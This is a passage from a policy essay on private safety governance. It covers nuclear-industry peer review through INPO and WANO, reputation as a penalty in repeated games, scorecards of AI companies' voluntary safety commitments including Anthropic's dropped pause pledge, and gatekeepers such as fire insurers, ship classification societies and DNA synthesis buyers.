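|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum | 63% | 82.6% | above 91% | above 93% |
| Automatic shutdowns per reactor a year | about 6 | almost 90% fewer than in 1980 | none at most plants | rose in 2023–24 after two record-low years |

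The 1995 figures come from Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) and the others from INPO. The output figures for 1995 and 2024 exclude losses that managers could not control, such as those from a grid fault, while INPO describes the other two as ordinary capacity factors. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little, but the overall rise is far too large to be explained by differing definitions. By 2007, workers' total radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had also fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

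Progress has since slowed. INPO wants to halve consequential events at plants from the 2021 level, but admits that this is proving difficult. It traced much of the recent rise in shutdowns to equipment such as main transformers and the pumps and pipes that supply water to make steam.

### How much INPO contributed

Researchers cannot compare INPO's members with similar American plants outside it, as they did for Responsible Care, because no such plants exist. They can only study the trend over time, and many other things changed in those years.

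After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes to control rooms, emergency procedures and operator training, and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. *The Regulatory Environment*, from the National Academies, describes nuclear power as one of the most heavily regulated American industries and lists INPO as one of many outside constraints on it. Companies also replaced troublesome parts, such as steam generators with leaking tubes. PNNL, a US government laboratory, says the industry's improvement programme succeeded "partly" because of INPO, and also mentions changes to plants and better maintenance.

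Many states deregulated their electricity markets from the late 1990s, and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and mergers were associated with a 10% increase in operating efficiency, mostly because reactors spent less time out of service. INPO inspected both deregulated and regulated reactors, so it is unlikely to explain that difference. But most of the fall in automatic shutdowns and about two-thirds of the rise in output had happened by 1995, so deregulation cannot explain those gains. The main candidates are INPO, the NRC and the companies' own efforts.

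The study that people cite for INPO's effect does not separate these causes. In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan (1998) built a computer simulation of how information moves through the nuclear industry and linked it to an existing model of a utility. Camacho reports that the results showed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The simulation shows how INPO could improve a plant's performance, but the size of the improvement depends on the model's assumption about how much plants learn from INPO, which is the point in dispute.

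The companies also stood to profit from many of the improvements. ISHN's *Safety pays in the nuclear industry* describes an analysis by Entergy, which owns several nuclear plants, of all American plants for 1997–99. Plants with fewer violations of NRC rules ran closer to full capacity and cost less to operate. This does not prove that safety saves money, because good managers may be good at both safety and running a plant efficiently. But if safety often does save money, INPO was mostly asking its members for the first kind of precaution in the ten-firm example, the kind that benefits the industry as a whole.

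Reliability is also only an indirect measure of the most important danger, a meltdown. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another one. That record makes it likely that the annual risk per reactor is below about one in 1,300, but at that rate a fleet of 94 reactors would still have a 7% chance of a meltdown each year. The true risk is probably much lower, but the record by itself cannot establish that, let alone show how much INPO contributed.

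INPO probably helped, perhaps a good deal, in its first 15 years. This conclusion rests more on how INPO works than on any measured effect. INPO gives chief executives information they would otherwise lack, from people who know the job, and executives who ignore it have to face their peers.

### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, as described in NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes, and the boric acid in it had eaten through six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the pressure. GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, called it the most serious safety issue to face the industry since Three Mile Island.

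An NRC team found that there had been signs of corrosion since at least 1998, according to Nuclear Engineering International. INPO inspected plants every two years, so it would normally have visited at least once in that time and probably twice. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of lessons from the incident, reports that an NRC task force thought the incident was preventable and blamed the owner, the industry and the NRC itself for not following up relevant experience at other plants. Sharing that kind of experience among plants was one of INPO's main jobs.

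The NRC had also let Davis-Besse postpone a shutdown that was meant for finding cracked tubes. If the same problem can get past both a private body and a public regulator, the two together give less protection than one might expect.

INPO's confidential report on the incident leaked to the New York Times later that year. In it, INPO identified the root cause as putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). An industry's shared interest in reliability gives the least protection against this kind of problem. Closing a reactor to inspect its lid costs money immediately, and the hole had caused no trouble while the reactor was running. A plant could therefore have excellent figures for output and shutdowns while its lid corroded.

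INPO told every plant to review the case with its managers, regularly assess its own respect for safety, and investigate any condition that nobody could readily explain. In 2003 it began special visits to check reactor cooling systems for leaks and corrosion, and its inspectors now examine each plant's safety culture. The NRC, not INPO, fined the owner more than $5 million.

The smaller visits that INPO introduced in 2021 save effort at plants that perform well, but they could make a similar problem harder to find. Slow corrosion might not show up in the data INPO uses to decide how many people to send.

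### The world association and Fukushima

The 1986 accident at Chernobyl led reactor operators around the world to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. Like INPO, it arranges peer reviews and keeps the results confidential. It has four regional centres, and INPO runs the one in Atlanta.

Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was a WANO member. In March 2011 the plant was hit by a tsunami more than twice as high as its design allowed for. The tsunami cut off the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. The company's staff had calculated in 2008 that a wave of that size was possible, but the company had not strengthened the plant. WANO's reviews at the time dealt mainly with how people ran a plant, and much less with whether its design could survive an extreme event. WANO also lacked the regulatory support that INPO had in the United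 States. Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so a company that ignored its peers had less to fear from the state.

WANO's members agreed on reforms later in 2011, including more frequent reviews with a wider scope. In 2007 each American plant had a WANO review about every six years. INPO's smaller visits now fall at the two-year mark between WANO reviews, which implies a WANO review about every four years. The reviews now cover emergency preparedness and fire protection, neither of which was on INPO's list of inspection areas in 2007. Japanese companies set up a national institute similar to INPO in 2012.

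These changes address gaps, but WANO still works across countries whose regulators differ greatly in strength, and its members do not all depend on one insurer. Politics can also interfere with the exchange of information. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC report, increasingly complex American export controls have reduced what INPO can share with WANO.

### Start-ups outside the system

INPO's membership has been complete because the companies that ran reactors were few, well established and tied to the same insurer. Dozens of newer companies now want to build reactors. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced designs, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. The pilot's goal was to have reactors sustaining fission by 4 July.

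Of the other eight, Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said some form of membership was possible but made no commitment. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy would not say whether they planned to join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply. The figure of one in nine makes the gap look somewhat worse than it is. The supplier programme is for sharing experience, inspections and grades come with a separate full membership, and most of these companies had no commercial plant to inspect. INPO also had 10 other reactor designers in the programme, confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and early talks with five.

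Some of the start-ups' reluctance is understandable. INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants, and an adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit to them because the NRC had not yet settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Cost could also be a problem. If a 10-megawatt reactor paid the same $1.2 million a year as a 1,000-megawatt one, it would pay 100 times as much per megawatt. INPO would probably have to charge small reactors less and send them smaller teams.

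The start-ups also have less to lose from an accident elsewhere than a company with a dozen working reactors. The established companies could lose a great deal if a start-up had an accident, so they have good reason to want the start-ups in INPO, but they have no direct way to make them join. Insurers might be able to do so later, since they look to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

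The NRC is planning to inspect existing plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the plan by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He may well be right, but INPO's inspections were already intrusive at Peach Bottom, and the company's executives kept their jobs until the NRC closed the plant.

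## Reputation as the penalty

Most private governance bodies cannot close a plant, and few have an insurer behind them as INPO does. When a member breaks the rules, often the most they can do is tell others and hope they stop dealing with the offender. This works only if a member expects to lose more from a damaged reputation than it gains by cheating.

Economists analyse this as a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with one another year after year and can respond to what somebody did last time. Call the one-off gain from cheating g and the chance that others find out p. L is what the cheat then loses each year because others shun it. The last number, d, is the weight that the member puts on next year, so a firm that values 100 next year as much as 90 now has a d of 0.9. If the shunning starts next year and never ends, the losses are worth L × (d + d² + d³ + …) today, which adds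 up to L × d/(1−d). The member does better by keeping the rule if

g < p × L × d/(1−d)

Say a company would save 10 by skipping a safety test and would lose 5 a year if its customers knew.

| | p | d | Expected loss | Does the company run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trade | 50% | 0.9 | 22.5 | Yes |
| Secrecy | 10% | 0.9 | 4.5 | No |
| Race | 50% | 0.6 | 3.75 | No |

With d at 0.9, the company runs the test only if the chance of discovery is above 22%. With p at 50%, it runs the test only if d is above 0.8.

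A company's d may be low because its managers doubt that their reputation will matter for long, even if they are patient. Suppose a company with a d of 0.9 sees a one-in-three chance each year that somebody wins the race for good, after which no company's reputation matters. It should then act as if d were 0.6. A race can also raise g. If skipping the test lets the company launch before a rival, and launching first is worth 30, the company will skip the test even under steady trade.

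Reputation also deters cheating only if customers remember it for long enough. If they come back after three years, the expected loss under steady trade drops from 22.5 to about 6, and cheating becomes profitable.

### Merchants and diamond dealers

At the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants often brought only samples and promised to deliver the rest later. A merchant could send poor goods and never return. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how reputation might have kept such merchants honest. In the model, honesty can be profitable even if two merchants never meet again, provided that a cheat's next partner knows what he did and refuses to trade with him. But if merchants never meet twice and know nothing about one another's past, they all cheat every time.

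Their solution is a judge who keeps records but cannot force anyone to do anything. Before a deal, a merchant can pay the judge to find out whether his partner has an unpaid judgment against him. A merchant whose partner cheats him can complain, and the judge may award compensation. The cheat can refuse to pay, but then the judgment stays on his record and later partners will turn him away. Only merchants who checked their partner beforehand may complain. Without that rule, merchants might free ride by skipping the fee and leaving others to check.

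In one of the paper's examples, an honest trade earns 1 and cheating earns 7, a gain of 6. A check costs a third of the profit on an honest trade, a complaint costs 3, and half of any compensation is lost before it reaches the victim. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 therefore gives the victim 3, just enough to make complaining worthwhile. If the cheat doesn't pay, he loses future trades worth two-thirds each, after the cost of checking. With a d of 0.9, those trades are worth 6 today, so he may as well pay. With a d of 0.8, they are worth only 2.7, so he keeps the money and leaves.

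Milgrom and colleagues also considered a judge who threatens to ruin an honest merchant's reputation unless the merchant pays a bribe. They found that the system can survive some such threats, because a judge known for honesty has a valuable business to lose.

The model shows how private records could have worked, but not that the fairs relied on them. In the usual picture, as Masten and Prufer (2014) describe it, the "law merchant" was a body of custom that arose spontaneously and was administered by private judges. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found instead that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with public authorities' policies.

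Edwards and Ogilvie also challenged the economic historian Avner Greif's famous account of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and relied on agents in distant ports. Greif had argued from the traders' letters that if an agent cheated one of them, none of the others would hire him. Edwards and Ogilvie reread the evidence and concluded that the traders also used courts and that there was little sign of collective punishment. Greif replied that courts had only a marginal role in keeping agents honest. Few letters survive from any one dispute, so it is hard to tell whether merchants avoided an agent because they had agreed to or because each had separately decided not to trust him.

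Lisa Bernstein, a legal scholar, described in 1992 how diamond dealers in New York sold valuable stones on a handshake and settled disputes through their club's own arbitrators. The club kept a case secret if the loser paid. Otherwise, it posted his name where other dealers would see it and told diamond exchanges abroad. A dealer who made a mistake could therefore pay and keep his good name, which made rulings easier to accept. But American courts would enforce the arbitrators' awards if necessary, so even this system had state backing.

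None of these cases shows that reputation is a sufficient penalty on its own. Where it did help, the circumstances were favourable. Traders knew whom they were dealing with, and a cheat could not easily return under another name. News of a default reached other traders before they had dealt with the cheat many times. Most importantly, the victims were trading partners who noticed at once when a delivery was short, and those who refused to deal with the cheat were protecting their own money.

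### Why disasters are different

Frontier AI developers are few and well known, so outsiders at least know whom to blame. The other conditions are harder to meet in any industry where the danger is a rare disaster.

A merchant who receives bad cloth knows it, but a skipped precaution usually has no visible result. In the earlier example of ten firms, the first precaution cut the yearly chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. A careless firm still has a 74% chance of going ten years without an accident, compared with 90% for a careful one, so their records will probably look the same. If only an accident can expose a careless firm, skipping the precaution raises its yearly chance of exposure by just two percentage points. With a p of 2% and a d of 0.9, L would have to be about 44 a year to outweigh the 8 that the precaution costs. Inspection can raise p by exposing carelessness before an accident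 happens. The pressure that nuclear chief executives put on one another depends on INPO's inspectors having been inside the plant.

The victims are also mostly outsiders. People who live near a chemical plant may never have bought anything from its owner, so they have no business to withdraw. The owner's customers could withdraw theirs, but they may be getting a cheaper or better product because of the risk. Milgrom and colleagues noticed a mild form of this problem among merchants, who are reluctant to join a boycott when it means giving up profitable trade.

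When a disaster does happen, the public may blame the whole industry. If customers leave all ten firms equally, L is zero, because L is the difference between what a cheat loses and what an honest member loses. The firms then have a reason to set up a governance body, but each has little reason to obey it.

A big enough disaster can also end the repeated dealings that reputation depends on. A firm worth 500 that does 5,000 of damage will go bankrupt, but it can lose only 500, so the other 4,500 does not deter it. Merchants who lost money to a cheat could use the news to avoid him next time. After an AI catastrophe on the scale that some developers warn about, there might be no future dealings in which a bad reputation could matter.

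### Scoring AI companies' promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report on their limitations, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check as outsiders. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text, and searched for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

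The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Some of the companies mostly don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applies to them. The scores therefore measure disclosure, a weaker test than an audit. Under the White House Accord of 2026, a later set of promises, companies hire outside auditors.

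The six companies that were then members of the Frontier Model Forum received the six highest scores. The same kind of comparison misled people about Responsible Care. The forum's members are large companies at the frontier, and five of them had developed prominent models before they signed, so they may well have had more to disclose regardless of their membership.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a promise that is easier to check. Twenty of them eventually agreed to publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable and what they would do if a model approached them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had not published a framework by late 2025, including all three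 Chinese signatories.

The other twelve companies published frameworks that left them a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, others can follow without breaking a promise.

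Old industries had decades to develop the practices behind these criteria, so low scores are not surprising. But a company could score 54%, triple the median, by copying the best existing practice on each criterion from its peers. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, however, and a company with a vague framework might behave better than one that ignores a precise framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as promises. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, used public material and a survey to collect evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators as a guide. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

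| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade for existential safety, a D+. This category covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

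The gaps between the top three and the bottom three are wide enough to be meaningful, but small differences probably are not. The panel leans towards people who are very worried about advanced AI. Mistral objected, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safeguards. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute.

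### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic has relied on a reputation for safety more than any of its rivals, so its record is a good test of what reputation can enforce. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

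One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but they took so long that more powerful models were out before they finished. Anthropic also said that governments had done less than it hoped, and that the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a RAND report that described protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

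An executive told TIME that there was no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and will grade itself on them. It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outside reviewers will review in some circumstances. Outsiders could learn more from these reports than they did from the old policy.

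The argument about competitors is serious, since a pause by one company might only let a less careful rival take the lead. But this risk was foreseeable in 2023, and a unilateral promise is useful only if the company keeps it when its rivals do not. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

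In the repeated game, p was 1 because Anthropic announced the change itself, so secrecy cannot explain why reputation failed to hold the company to its promise. Either g was very large, as one would expect in a race, or the company did not expect to lose much.

The Future of Life Institute's overall grades support the second possibility. Its reviewers criticised the change and recommended reversing it, but Anthropic kept its C+ and remained in first place. Three of Anthropic's closest rivals had also weakened their pledges, so a customer who wanted to punish it by switching would have struggled to find a frontier developer with a firmer promise.

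By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. Each would stop only if rivals in several countries stopped at the same time, on terms everyone could verify. Reputation can do little to enforce such a promise, because a company doesn't break it by continuing while its rivals continue.

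### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its safety branding to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers' complaints include the weakened pause commitment and lobbying against AI safety bills.

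The signatories include Nobel laureates, the psychologist Steven Pinker, well-known AI safety researchers, founders of other AI companies, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed, as did David Krueger, a reviewer for the institute's index. Anthropic's first place in that index does not contradict their view, since the best of nine companies can still be unsafe.

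The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatures. Investors might have paid more without the statement, and the company could still lose staff or customers later. But one day is very little time to change the price of a sale that size, and some investors may see fewer limits on development as a reason to buy.

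Merchant boycotts worked because everyone wanted the same thing from a trading partner, whereas AI companies have audiences that want opposite things. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company had earlier given up a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That is evidence that it will sometimes accept a financial loss to keep a promise, but it also means that a reputation for caution can lose a company some of its customers.

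### Whether grades change conduct

Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey of the companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said more than half of them had answered the latest one, after almost no interest at first. This shows that companies care about their grades, but answering a survey takes little effort and directly improves the grade.

Some grades have risen. In the first index, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, with Meta failing, according to a forum post about *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By summer 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached a C and Meta a D+. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework in the meantime, which is the kind of change the grades are meant to encourage. But the institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal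 deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, and those deadlines could explain the improvement equally well. Of the eight companies that also had a grade in winter 2025, four had a lower grade by the following summer and only Meta had a higher one.

Setting an example may have changed companies' behavior more than grading has. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that the policy pushed its own staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is Anthropic's own account, and its rivals may already have been preparing frameworks. Still, the filters exist, and Anthropic's promise gave it a reason to finish them before launching a model.

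None of this evidence separates the effect of a score from everything else that happened at the same time. A better test would grade companies on some practices and quietly track similar, ungraded ones. If only the graded practices improved, the grades would be the likely cause, although companies might have shifted effort away from the ungraded ones.

AI companies also have no equivalent of the merchants' judge. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates accountability under the companies' voluntary commitments as "failing", because the companies do not have to justify themselves to any outside body and no such body can impose consequences. The rating is one person's judgement, but a dispute over Anthropic illustrates the gap. Anthropic says it revised a policy that had become unrealistic, its critics say it broke a promise, and nobody has the authority to hear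 both sides and record a decision.

A judge's record was also simpler to use than a table of grades, because a merchant needed to know only whether his partner had an unpaid judgment. The partner could clear his name by paying it. An AI scorecard could similarly list each dated promise, whether the company kept it, and what the company must do to remedy a failure. The eight companies that published no framework after Seoul would be easy to record, but the record would penalize them only if others refused to deal with them.

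California has begun to back such promises with legal penalties. As Stelling and colleagues explain, the state law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It is not yet clear what counts as a violation, and a company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vaguer ones. The maximum fine is also small compared with the money a developer can raise, since Anthropic's share sale brought in 81,000 times as much.

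## Insurers, buyers and browser makers as enforcers

A bad reputation hurts a company only if the people it deals with act on it. The penalty is more certain when a gatekeeper controls something the company needs and refuses to supply it. For example, most people cannot buy a home without a mortgage, and Logue (2015) points out in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* that they cannot get the mortgage without insuring the house. An insurer can therefore set conditions for owning a home, although no law gives it that power.

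A gatekeeper can enforce a safety rule without controlling the whole market. Suppose a supplier makes a profit of 10 on every 100 of sales, and following the rule would reduce that profit by 2. If buyers responsible for more than 20% of its sales insist on the rule, the supplier loses more by refusing than by complying. If complying also slows deliveries and drives away a tenth of its customers, the threshold rises to 28%. But a supplier that can sell a careful service to the buyers who insist and a cheaper one to everyone else may follow the rule only for the first group.

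The gatekeeper also needs a reason to enforce the rule. Maurer argues in *Self-Governance in Science* that private enforcement is much more credible when the enforcers expect their own businesses to suffer if someone breaks the standard.

| | Gatekeeper | What it asks for | What a refused firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical goods | Fire insurers | A safety label | Customers who want insurable buildings |
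| Ships | Insurers, ports and cargo owners | A certificate of sound condition | Insurance, cargo and entry to ports |
| Synthetic DNA | Large buyers | Screening of orders | Those buyers' business |
| Web certificates | Browser makers | Compliance with issuing rules | Nearly all its customers |

### Fire insurers and the UL label

When electric lighting was new, insurers had no good way to tell which lamps and wires would start fires. In 1893 they sent an electrician, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, and partly because of his work they agreed to insure the fair. The next year, in a room above a fire patrol station, he founded the laboratory that became UL with money from fire insurers and some manufacturers. According to UL's own history (2019), his first report covered an asbestos paper that its maker described as fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill found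 that it was fireproof but absorbed water.

A manufacturer sent in a sample and paid for the test whether or not the product passed. In the 1910s, about half of the products passed. Councils of outside experts, many of them prominent insurers, had to approve the laboratory's findings.

*Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 speech in which Merrill called it a "fallacy" to judge a large output from a test on one sample. By then UL inspectors were visiting about 1,000 factories, daily if necessary, and allowing its label only on goods that matched the approved sample. In some industries UL also retested goods that had been in use for months or years. Manufacturers used 40 million labels in the year before the speech, and by 1923 they were using 50 million a month.

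Certification was optional, but Maurer says companies without it regularly lost market share. In 1917 UL separated its finances from the insurers' national board and began to fund itself from manufacturers' fees. This resembles the arrangement that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits, except that fire insurers still decided whether the label was worth anything and would have to pay for fires if UL became lax. Maurer thinks this pushed UL to find creative ways of meeting manufacturers' needs while refusing compromises that would alienate insurers.

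That protection had weakened by the end of the century, or at least failed in some important cases. *UL Drawing Fire on Product-Safety Tests* (Los Angeles Times, 1999) describes the Omega fire sprinkler, which UL had approved without considering how its parts would react over the years with chemicals in the water supply. The defect came to light after sprinklers failed in two fires, more than 15 years after the first approval. The failure rate was 30%. UL blamed installation and local water for more than two years, even after the manufacturer had recalled millions of sprinklers.

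By then more than 90% of UL's revenue came from companies whose products it tested, and it rarely tested products after they left the factory. Insurers were badly placed to notice the problem, since a faulty sprinkler costs them nothing until there is a fire. UL replied that very few of the 17,000 product types it tested presented a substantial hazard. Even Jesse Aronstein, an engineer who had challenged its standards for 20 years, thought a product with the mark was probably safer than it would be without UL.

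### Ships and their class certificates

A classification society writes technical rules for ships, inspects ships against them and issues a class certificate to those that pass. Lloyd's Register, whose profits now support a charity, grew out of a list that London insurers drew up in the 1760s so they could judge a ship without seeing it. Shipowners thought its grades were unfair and started a rival list in 1799. The competition nearly ruined both, and they merged in 1834.

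Insurers still normally require a ship to keep its class. These insurers include the dozen mutual clubs that cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against third-party claims. Many governments also have classification societies carry out the safety inspections that treaties require, so a ship that loses its class may lack the papers that port officials check. Oil companies usually won't charter a tanker without class either.

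Shipowners choose and pay the classification societies that inspect their ships. An owner facing an expensive repair could move the ship to another society and hope for a more lenient inspector, a practice known as class hopping. In the 1990s, the main societies' international association tried to stop this by agreeing that a society taking over a ship should make sure the owner had done the repairs the previous society required.

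Several classification societies had covered the *Erika*, a tanker built in 1975, before the Italian society RINA took over in 1998. In November 1999 a RINA inspector saw corrosion but postponed a closer examination until the new year. On 12 December the ship broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Total, the oil company that had chartered the ship, had also accepted it through its own vetting service. In 2012, after a long criminal case, France's highest court upheld RINA's conviction, and RINA, Total and two other defendants were liable for about €200 million in damages.

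The *Prestige*, a 26-year-old tanker, broke up off Spain in November 2002 and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. The American Bureau of Shipping had inspected it that May. Spain sued the society in New York and lost, because an appeals court found no good evidence that the society had been reckless. The trouble was wider than class hopping to lenient newcomers, because the society that had certified the *Prestige* was long established.

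The European Union responded by increasing public oversight of ships and the private classification societies that inspect them. After the *Erika*, it required tougher port inspections, let ports ban ships that inspectors had repeatedly detained, and strengthened its power to withdraw recognition from a society. It also began to phase out single-hull tankers, and sped this up after the *Prestige*. Since 2009 it has been able to fine societies up to 5% of their turnover from work covered by the EU rules. The societies also tightened their procedure for transferring ships between societies.

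Tankers now spill much less oil. ITOPF, a body that shipowners fund to respond to spills, counted about eight large tanker spills a year in the 1990s, three in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Classification societies probably contributed to the decline, but so did double hulls and port inspectors, and the number of large spills had already fallen by two-thirds between the 1970s and the 1990s.

Owners can also leave the system if the cargo pays well enough. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions. Many of them are insured by little-known companies and certified by classification societies outside the main association.

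### Buyers of synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies. Because some sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin, many companies screen both the order and the customer. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out that screening costs companies money and may lose them customers who want faster delivery.

The DNA synthesis industry began to organise early, partly so that any regulation would be sensible. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that seven companies formed a consortium in 2006, but it relied on volunteers and eventually lapsed. By the summer of 2009, an association of German firms was finishing a code of conduct under which software would check each order and a human expert would examine doubtful ones. Experts were expensive,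 and the price of DNA was falling. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then proposed a quicker, cheaper but less thorough method in which software alone would compare orders with a list of known dangers.

The two companies backing the cheaper standard withdrew it by September, although its lower cost might have been expected to help it win. In November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose rules did require human review and closely resembled the German code.

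Loke reports that large pharmaceutical companies used their buying power to press DNA manufacturers to screen. These companies are more visible to the public and to regulators than their suppliers, so they have more to lose from a scandal. There were few large manufacturers at the time, so pressure on a handful of firms could change most of the industry. Loke's account is second-hand, though, and relies mostly on Maurer's book. Epstein and colleagues mention a different influence: criticism that the cheap method was worse than what many firms already did.

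Maurer gives an older example of dominant firms imposing rules on their trading partners. In the 1930s the members of an American fashion guild, who made 60% of the country's quality women's clothing, refused to sell to shops they considered unethical. At least 12,000 shops followed the guild's rules, more than half of them under protest. The guild audited shops and held trials until the Supreme Court struck the scheme down under competition law.

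The gene synthesis consortium now has 36 members with about 80% of the world market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Companies that earn more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis can vote, and smaller ones can join without a vote. The consortium has no formal way of holding members to account, and both members and non-members have had gaps in their screening.

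It may also have become harder for a few private buyers to police the industry. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) describes the market as competitive and fragmented, and treats this as a reason not to worry that large firms will use screening rules to shut out small ones. But in a fragmented market, buyers also have more suppliers to check, and a customer refused by one supplier has more others to try.

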